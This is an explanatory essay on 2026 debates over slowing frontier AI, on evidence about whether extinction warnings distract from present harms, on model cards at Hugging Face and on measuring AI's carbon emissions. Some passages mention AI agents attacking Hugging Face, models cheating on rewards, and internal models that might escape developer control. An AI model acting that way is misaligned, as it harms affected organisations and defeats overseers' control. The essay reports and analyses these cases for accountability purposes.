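On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison gave 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to start his own company. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

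The letter was more modest than the pause letter of 2023. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to stop work at once. The letter also came from employees of the leading companies, who were asking a government to be able to restrain their own employers. That makes it harder to dismiss as advertising, although established companies could also benefit from rules that slow their rivals.

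They turned to government because none of the companies wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. The Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* includes a guess that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%, because its researchers and investors would go to competitors. The company most concerned about safety would also lose its influence if it dropped out. The post therefore favors having each company promise to slow down if all its competitors do.

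Amodei went further in his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, working inside the company to check safety practices and investigate incidents. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, with government help where necessary. He did not want companies to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

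According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, and Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also expressed support. Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Amodei's requests included waivers from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from coordinating, and this gave critics something specific to object to. Altman replied that companies could begin without the waivers.

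Amodei also conceded that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. This supports Mitchell's complaint that people were overestimating the AI of the time. But the extinction statement was about where the technology might lead, so the concession does not count against it.

In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. He was reacting partly to a claim that Anthropic's Claude had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Common Dreams noted that nobody had yet verified the proof. The same month, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

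### Hugging Face's answers

The pacing letter was for people at companies that build the most powerful models. Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built, so its staff were outside that group. Willison mentions no signatory from Hugging Face, though he names only a few of the people who signed. Even if no Hugging Face staff signed, that would be little evidence of what they think, since the letter wasn't meant for them. The company's list of policy documents ends in March 2026, before these calls, so it can't show how the company responded to them.

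Delangue has said more on this subject than anyone else at the company. Observer interviewed him for *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*, apparently before the July letter. He accepted that existential risk is worth studying but said it should not monopolize the conversation, and he preferred to discuss bias, misinformation and the disruption of work. He blamed the fascination with doom on science fiction and on people's habit of projecting human motives onto software, much as Luccioni and her coauthors did in their paper on AI's vocabulary.

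On the day the pacing letter came out, Delangue asked OpenAI to release complete records of what its agents had done to Hugging Face and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cybersecurity work, Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. He called the attack the first by autonomous agents and wanted an "unprecedented response", but his remedy was to share more information and build better defenses. In August he attributed the attack to engineering mistakes and warned that American developers were "building in silos" and might fall behind, according to Quartz (2026). That worry makes him unlikely to welcome a slowdown.

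By November 4, Delangue was willing to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. Speaking in Miami, he put it close to zero and defended open models as part of the answer to AI's dangers. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out that this is a personal judgment and that no investigation of the attack produced such an estimate. His estimate therefore has the same weakness as Hinton's, and it goes well beyond Luccioni's remark that nobody knows the future.

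The researchers' position differs from his. Luccioni had left Hugging Face before the July letter, so her later views are not those of the company's staff. Mitchell had argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. For that one kind of system, she wanted a stricter limit than the letter's signatories did, although she had been one of the sharpest critics of the pause letter.

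### Causes that both kinds of risk share

Mitchell's position on agents shows that someone can distrust talk of extinction and still want developers to hold back. One reason is that present harms and extinction risk share some causes. A company rushing to release a model has less time to test it for racial bias or to find out whether it will break out of a test environment. Secrecy keeps outsiders in either camp from checking the company's claims, and weak oversight means nobody forces it to fix its mistakes.

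Amodei lists economic disruption as well as loss of control among AI's dangers, and Delangue lists the disruption of work. Delangue's demand for OpenAI's records and Amodei's plan for outside evaluators would both make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own conduct. People who disagree completely about the chance of extinction could support either measure.

But problems with a shared cause may still need different remedies. Evaluators who work only on alignment may never look at discrimination or energy use unless someone assigns them that too. Slowing the development of the most advanced models would do nothing about the facial recognition systems that police already use. The two sides also usually disagree about whether companies should publish model weights.

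## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Luccioni's charge of misdirection is a claim about cause and effect. If she is right, people who hear about extinction do less about discrimination, surveillance or pollution than they would have done otherwise. In 2023 both sides mostly asserted their answer. Researchers have since collected some evidence, but it covers several different things that the warnings could displace:

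- public concern, which an experiment can test by changing what people read and asking how worried they are
- news coverage, which researchers can count
- research money and effort, which show up in grants and published papers
- lawmakers' time, which leaves traces in bills, reports and summit agendas

A change in any of these would not prove the charge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the argument into steps. Critics who say that the warnings distract people by feeding hype and investment, for example, have to show that hype increased, that the warnings caused the increase and that the extra hype took attention from present harms. ChatGPT came out a few months before the warnings and could have caused both the hype and the fear. Almost all the evidence except experiments has this problem.

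### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

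Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In May and June they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, a few will seem to be confirmed by chance. The adjusted P-values account for this. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

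| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
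| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not lower people's estimates of its capacity to cause immediate harm, and in February they raised them. The only result that supports the critics is the lower impact rating in May, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in June. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small drop but not with one as large as May's.

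Five headlines are limited exposure, however, and a survey taken in one sitting reveals little about the effect of months of coverage. The critics were also complaining about choices between the two kinds of risk, and rating scales don't require a choice, since a participant can give both 9 out of 10. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in February and May, which come closer to a choice, but their main test of distraction uses the ratings. The participants were also members of the public, who don't set research budgets or schedule hearings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

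Some campaigners doubt that extinction holds the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and other organizations, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI more. If talk of extinction doesn't hold people's attention, it is unlikely to distract them from other worries for long.

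In late 2023 a writer who works in AI governance examined five kinds of evidence on whether warnings of extinction displace concern about present harms: policies, web searches, social media followers, funding and the history of environmentalism. The writer admitted to being closer to the people who fear extinction and called each kind of evidence weak, but thought that together they gave some reason to believe the warnings had not yet drawn attention or money away from present harms.

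The writer analysed Google search data from January 2022 onward, using a statistical model meant to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much figures usually vary, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1, while most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model works only if no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, and the writer conceded that some probably did.

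Critics of the warnings also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after spring 2023 as before, with sudden jumps for Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. A public dispute can make both sides better known, although a critic's fame does not necessarily help the people she speaks up for.

### News coverage

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. With the help of a language model, it identified 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and sorted the effects into categories, so one article could count in several. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9%. Existential risks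 appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

The last two figures could lend Luccioni some support, since extinction received almost four times as much coverage as the environment. Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about extinction than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and less about the environment (0.7% against 2.4%). Talk of extinction could be displacing coverage of the environment, but ordinary political differences over environmental issues could also produce this pattern. Jobs and politics also received far more coverage than extinction, so extinction is not the obvious reason the environment was neglected.

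The numbers are approximate. The language model often put effects in different categories than human readers did, and the researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. They also pooled almost three years of news, so readers cannot tell from the totals whether coverage of discrimination fell after the extinction statement.

The same team studied six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones focused more on chatbots' weak safeguards. Yet the right-leaning outlets also had the highest share of articles on discrimination and toxic content, at 36.1%, against 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. Some of those articles were about alleged bias against conservatives, whereas left-leaning outlets covered cases such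 as Porcha Woodruff's arrest. The outlets most focused on extinction therefore still covered discrimination, but often a different kind from the one that worries Mitchell.

If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, coverage should shift away from those harms over time. The best available evidence on this is from Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that Swedish media articles put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onward. This is the opposite of what the critics feared, though Sweden may not be typical.

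### Research money and effort

Funders continued to support the critics in the months after the warnings. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, raising its annual support from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Annual support for DAIR, which had published the reply to the pause letter, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without specifying a period.

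The governance writer who collected these funding figures pointed out that foundations can take months to decide on a grant. Foundations may therefore have decided on some of the 2023 grants before the warnings. Growth in a few grants also doesn't show how much more the same organizations would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction, or how much money went to research on extinction instead.

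In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between about 5% and 7% because the conferences nearly tripled in size.

Silva concludes that safety is overshadowing ethics. The best evidence comes from the large conferences on machine learning and language processing, where ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4%. But ethics research also grew over those years, though much more slowly than safety research, and the total number of ethics papers almost quadrupled.

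Most of the safety papers were also about something other than extinction. Silva's definition of safety covers work on aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, and 72% of the papers were about interpreting how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or alignment training. Companies that sell chatbots need this research whether or not they fear extinction. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

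Present harms could still have received less attention if researchers who would have studied discrimination chose safety instead. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and no safety paper named Black communities. A researcher who moved from ethics to safety would therefore usually be leaving the subjects Mitchell cares about. Silva counted papers and did not follow careers, so the figures cannot show how many people made that move.

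### Lawmakers, summits and company rules

The fullest argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is about the limits of institutions. In the 2023 Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics cannot consider every risk at once. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a frightening subject can crowd out others. The researchers compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid strike, which could wipe out humanity. Governments spend little on preventing one because it is unlikely and the money would come from more urgent problems.

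They objected to making extinction a global priority but wanted some research on it to continue. They even thought talk of rogue AI could help by drawing policymakers' attention to AI safety. But they claimed that putting extinction first may make it harder to deal with known harms, while putting known harms first does not make it harder to prevent extinction.

Limited attention alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because time spent fighting discrimination is also time not spent preventing extinction. Richards and his coauthors must also assume that work on present problems will prevent extinction too. They argue that it will, because an AI would need a fully automated economy before it could do without people, and humans could intervene at many points before then. Someone who expects AI to escape control sooner will reject the asymmetry.

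In their essay, they also warn that limits on open release, meant to stop a rogue AI, could weaken efforts to make AI transparent. This problem is separate from displacement because such limits could hurt people even if lawmakers had unlimited time.

American policy since 2023 offers little support for the displacement argument. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". The same year, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes. The Trump administration later began to dismantle Biden's AI policies, but it did so because it saw them as barriers to innovation.

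State governments paid even less attention to extinction. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied reports from 18 state AI committees, nearly all published after the warnings of 2023. None of the reports discussed AI that pursues its own goals, while 61% discussed discrimination or toxic content. The committees wrote less about risks than about benefits, and 11 of the 18 wanted to use AI for economic growth. In these states, the hope of economic gain seems to draw more attention away from present harms than the fear of extinction does.

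International meetings fit the critics' account better. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labor is reasonable only if those other bodies do deal with those problems. The 2025 summit in Paris took up a much wider range of subjects.

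Company rules show a similar imbalance. Leading developers' safety frameworks set out when a company must restrict a model. Silva notes that they concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no equivalent trigger for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it. Silva also names government safety institutes among the bodies that now decide which risks researchers measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review contrasts this argument with Hoes and Gilardi's result and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

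Nobody has shown, however, that these institutions would have worked on discrimination if they had not worked on catastrophes. A government might have set up a safety institute with new money, which would have taken nothing from work on present harms, or with money and staff from a team that worked on bias.

### How to test the remaining claim

The survey experiments provide their strongest evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms. The claim that these warnings divert institutions' attention is still largely untested. Testing it would require records that start before 2023 and track the same funders, officials and researchers over time.

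Grant records could show whether foundations that began to fund work on extinction cut their spending on discrimination or found the money elsewhere. Researchers' publication histories could show how many moved from ethics to safety, and transcripts could show how many hours a parliamentary committee spent on each subject. Because ChatGPT came to most committees' attention at about the same time, researchers could compare committees that heard prominent warnings about extinction with similar ones that did not. They could also run an experiment in which officials or grant officers read about extinction or something else for several weeks, then divide a fixed budget among AI risks.

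Even clear evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms would not show that anyone had made a mistake. The governance writer drew a comparison with environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, yet environmentalists devote much of their effort to climate change, whose worst effects are still to come. Whether they have their priorities right depends on how bad climate change will be. The same is true of AI, so the writer thought that both sides should argue less about distraction and more about how large the risks are.

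## Documenting models and data to hold developers to account

Mitchell and her coauthors answered the pause letter in 2023 by asking for laws that would make companies document their models. Mitchell had already helped design a form for this at Google, called the model card. She, Gebru and seven colleagues presented it at a conference in January 2019.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that bias in commercial systems had come to light only after the systems were in use and the people they failed complained. Anyone choosing a model had no way to find out beforehand. The nine researchers therefore proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page card with each model, stating, among other things, who it works badly for. The format was also chosen for a tactical reason: Google promoted staff for launching things, as Mitchell told the Senate in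 *Oversight of AI* (2024), and a card was ethics work that a team could launch.

### What goes into a card

A card has nine sections. The table lists what each contains, with entries from one of the paper's example cards, which describes a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer states | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made it and when, version, type, license, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018; a neural network |
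| Intended use | Purposes and users in mind, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, describing pictures to blind people; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Gender and age; also skin type, camera and lighting, which the data did not cover |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and why the developer chose them | Four error rates |
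| Evaluation data | Test data, the reason for using it and any preparation | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same, where possible | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by gender, by age and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | Faces of public figures only |
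| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests needed | No results for race or skin type; only two genders |

The paper calls for less disclosure about training data than about test data. It says test datasets should be public so that outsiders can repeat the tests, but if the training data is secret, the developer need only give basic facts, such as how many examples come from each group. The paper's other example is a card for Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of online comments. That card lists the training data as proprietary. This concession made cards easier for companies to accept, but it let them withhold the information that would best explain a model's biases.

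### Why an average is not enough

The central demand of the paper is that developers break down their test results by group. Suppose a company tests a face-matching system on 1,000 people and it makes 30 mistakes. The company can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. These invented figures show what the average could hide:

| Group | People tested | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 4 | 1% |
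| Lighter-skinned women | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned men | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

Darker-skinned women make up 5% of the people tested but account for half the mistakes. Results broken down by gender or skin tone alone would not reveal the size of the problem, because the error rate is 5.1% for all women (23 of 450) and 9% for all darker-skinned people (18 of 200). The 30% error rate for darker-skinned women appears only when the company combines the two categories.

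Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the same point with a failed 1976 discrimination lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

Results from small groups are also imprecise. With only 50 people tested, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% figure runs from about 19% to 44%, and the paper asks developers to report such intervals. It also asks them to separate different kinds of mistake, since the operator of a surveillance system may worry most about people it misses, while the people under surveillance have more to fear from false matches. The smile detector wrongly labeled older men as smiling more often than it did other groups, but it also missed a larger share of real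 smiles among men in general.

To run such tests, a developer needs data labeled by race, gender or age, and the paper concedes that it is not always clear whether datasets should have such labels. It recommends labels that people choose for themselves, or a clear note that someone else assigned them. The paper's own example used CelebA, which had no labels for skin type, so the example could not include a test for the bias that had helped motivate the paper.

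### Cards on Hugging Face

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, trace how Hugging Face adopted model cards after Mitchell moved there. A card is a text file stored with the model's weights, and its contents fill much of the model's web page. The card begins with labels that software can read, such as the model's license, its languages, its training datasets and the older model it was built from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these labels to draw family trees of models across several generations.

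Hugging Face also provides a template and a writing tool for people who don't want to edit the file by hand. However, the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. In the company's own study, users found the sections on limitations and intended uses the hardest to write.

### BLOOM's data and license

BigScience, the open project that built BLOOM, applied the same approach to training data. It trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project assembled the collection. The paper's authors include Mitchell, Luccioni, Jernite and Pistilli.

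Volunteers first built a catalogue of 252 sources, partly at events with local groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The project then collected the texts in a common format that recorded where each document came from. To remove menus, advertisements and other clutter, participants used a tool that showed how each cleaning step changed the text, and native speakers helped adjust the steps for their languages.

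The project was designed around careful documentation, and participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of ROOTS. But the other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of pages from a general sweep of the web, which the project filtered with native speakers' help. The researchers feared that leaving out this kind of data would make it hard to compare BLOOM with earlier models.

The documentation lets outsiders find faults. ROOTS has about 1,322 gigabytes of text in Eurasian languages and only 0.4 gigabytes in African languages. Laurençon and colleagues also disclose that a software bug limited the code taken from GitHub to programs under the GPL family of licenses.

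BigScience released a large part of ROOTS, but only to people who committed to the project's ethical charter. Mitchell has worked on similar "gating" for models at Hugging Face. She told The Indian Express that users have to register and give a reason for wanting a model, which makes them accountable for how they use it.

The project wrote restrictions on use into BLOOM's license, an early example of a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Many developers instead put restrictions in a separate policy on a website, which Chae and colleagues explain can cause two problems. American courts have generally been skeptical of linked terms that users had no clear notice of, and a standard open-source license such as Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that it can override a separate policy. Putting the restrictions in the license avoids this conflict.

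The restrictions may still be hard to enforce. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and a developer usually cannot see what people do with copies they have downloaded. The restrictions also mean that BLOOM, a project devoted to openness, has a license that does not meet the standard definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, does not allow a license to exclude particular fields of use.

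Licenses with use policies have nevertheless become more common among the models people download, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). But Laufer and colleagues found that people who adapt a model and publish the result tend to replace a restrictive license with a more permissive one, sometimes against the original terms, so a restriction can disappear the first time someone adapts the model.

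### What developers leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of model cards on Hugging Face. Two of its eight authors worked for the company. On October 1, 2022, the platform had 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to search the cards for keywords and identify which sections developers had filled in.

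| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked. When they did report test results, they tended to give averages for the whole test set, which the original proposal was meant to prevent. Software had automatically generated about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact.

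Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed model card makes a model more popular. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 models that had almost no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models whose pages they left alone. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the first batch of 26 models, about the same as in the comparison group, and by 29% for the second batch of 16 (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%).

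The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because they uploaded the second batch only a week later, and its three weeks also included Thanksgiving. The trial gives developers some reason to hope that a card will attract users, but it cannot show that cards make anyone more accountable. A card could succeed by warning people away from an unsuitable model, which would reduce downloads.

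More models now have cards. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models in 2025 and found that 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words. Cards tended to become shorter and more formulaic as people adapted one model from another. Chae and colleagues found that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a card and 75.2% included safety information. Within that group, more popular models were not better documented. Practice varied mainly by company, and Google and Meta mentioned safety topics more often than Alibaba's Qwen.

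It is much less clear that the cards' contents have improved. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 cards covered a model's design, test measures and computing needs, but only about 60% named uses to avoid. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Both samples are small. The largest recent survey, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used a program to extract information from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found training or related datasets for 39.4% of them, technical limitations for 16.7%, a safety assessment for 9.8% and energy use for just 19 models.

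These figures may be too low. The program found no statement of intended use for any model, although the smaller studies found such statements in many cards, so it probably missed other information too. The share of models with documented limitations is close to the 17.4% of cards in 2022, but the two studies measured different things. Together they show no sign of a large improvement, even though cards have become more common.

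### Documentation and alignment

A model card describes a model's behavior to outsiders, while alignment research tries to change that behavior. If a card lists a 30% error rate for darker-skinned women, someone still has to retrain or withdraw the model. Customers then need test results to check a company's claim that it has fixed the problem.

Developers of advanced models combine the two in system cards, which extend model cards to the whole product, including the filters and other software around the model. These documents often report tests for dangerous abilities or deception as well as for bias. Some researchers also want developers to write safety cases, a practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Alignment researchers would have to supply much of the evidence,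 and others could check the document for gaps.

Chae and colleagues propose that developers document a model's alignment in a "safety card" that lists the methods used and the other systems that shaped the model. When a company trains its model on another model's answers, the new model may also learn to refuse some of the same requests. Anyone who later adapts the new model cannot tell where its safety behavior came from unless the company discloses this training.

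In these cases, each kind of work makes the other more useful, though the two can still compete for people and money within a company. Writing a card takes less than an hour, but the tests behind a good one take far longer, and the same staff may have to choose between measuring error rates by group and checking whether a model deceives its users. If a rule required only one of these tests, the company would probably choose that one.

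Large developers' disclosures suggest that secrecy is a bigger problem than competition between the two. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies annually, found that they usually publish results on their models' capabilities and risks but reveal little about their methods, rarely involve outsiders and seldom give enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Both Mitchell and an alignment researcher outside these companies would want the missing information.

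Mitchell told the Senate that the solutions to present harms and existential risk are "largely the same". She wants researchers to find out which training data leads to which behavior, so that they can predict a model's faults before its release. This works best for things a model learns from examples, such as slurs or instructions for making a bomb. But developers also train models by trial and error, rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model can discover a way to cheat that even a perfect catalogue of its training texts would not reveal. Developers can report such cheating in a model card if a tester catches it, but preventing it is a problem for alignment research.

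### Objections to relying on cards

The most obvious weakness of model cards is that developers write their own. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading claims. They recommended outside audits, deliberate attempts to make models fail, and better ways for users to report problems. If a model's weights are open, outsiders can also repeat the tests.

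A developer can also fill in a section without disclosing anything useful. Chae and colleagues complain that developers give warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing what tests they ran or when the model failed. Among the 100 most downloaded models in 2022, 89% of the sections on limitations contained disclaimers, for example that the model was not meant for commercial products. Such warnings can protect users, but they can also shift responsibility from the developer to the user, which is the opposite of what Mitchell wanted.

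*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) examines one remedy for empty sections, which is to have a language model write them. This could help when the information already exists in code or a research paper, but the model cannot supply results for a test that nobody ran. The paper also cites interviews in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. Automatic text can also make cards look more complete than they are. In the survey by Erfan and colleagues, almost every record had a description of the model, but only 211 of 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

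Laws can require better documentation, and the EU AI Act and a 2025 California law both make developers disclose safety risks. But these requirements apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computation, so they don't cover most of the models on Hugging Face. The platform could require complete model cards itself, but that would burden students and hobbyists, some of whom might fill in the cards with empty phrases.

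Cards may also fail to reach the people with most at stake. In the original paper, one intended use of cards was to help people harmed by a model seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that cards suit engineers and regulators better than the people a model affects. A person arrested after a false match may not know which system the police used. A card could still help that person's lawyer or an investigative journalist if the police disclose the model's name.

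The 2018 proposal covers only released models, which is its most serious gap for people who fear extinction. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it, and in that time the model could help build its successor or escape its developers' control. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a card published at release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Mitchell argued in her testimony that companies could disclose sensitive information to accredited bodies or independent experts under a confidentiality agreement. Regulators could partly close the gap by applying the same arrangement to internal models, but they would first have to require companies to tell them that such models exist.

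## Measuring the energy use and carbon emissions of AI

Hardly any model cards state how much energy a model uses, and much of Luccioni's research at Hugging Face tried to supply the missing numbers. A case such as a wrongful arrest shows that AI can hurt someone, while energy measurements let researchers compare models and add up the effects of a whole industry. The totals depend heavily on what the researchers count and where the computers are.

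### How to calculate a model's emissions

Developers train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. To estimate the electricity, researchers multiply the hours that all the GPUs ran by the power each one draws. Many then multiply by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20%. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model of that name, uses this formula. The last step is to multiply by the carbon intensity of the local grid, the amount of greenhouse gas released for each kilowatt-hour of electricity:

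energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Researchers give the result as carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other gases according to how much they warm the planet.

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, applied this method to the model that BigScience had built. Training took 1,082,990 GPU-hours on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and the chips were rated at 400 watts. The researchers left PUE out of their main figure:

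1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh

433,196 kWh × 57 g/kWh = 24.7 tonnes

Jean Zay's PUE of 1.2 would raise the result to about 30 tonnes. The 400 watts is an upper limit because it is the most heat the chip was designed to give off under a typical heavy load. Luccioni and her coauthors could not track actual power use for the whole run, but they saw that the GPUs were almost fully busy.

### BLOOM on a dirtier grid

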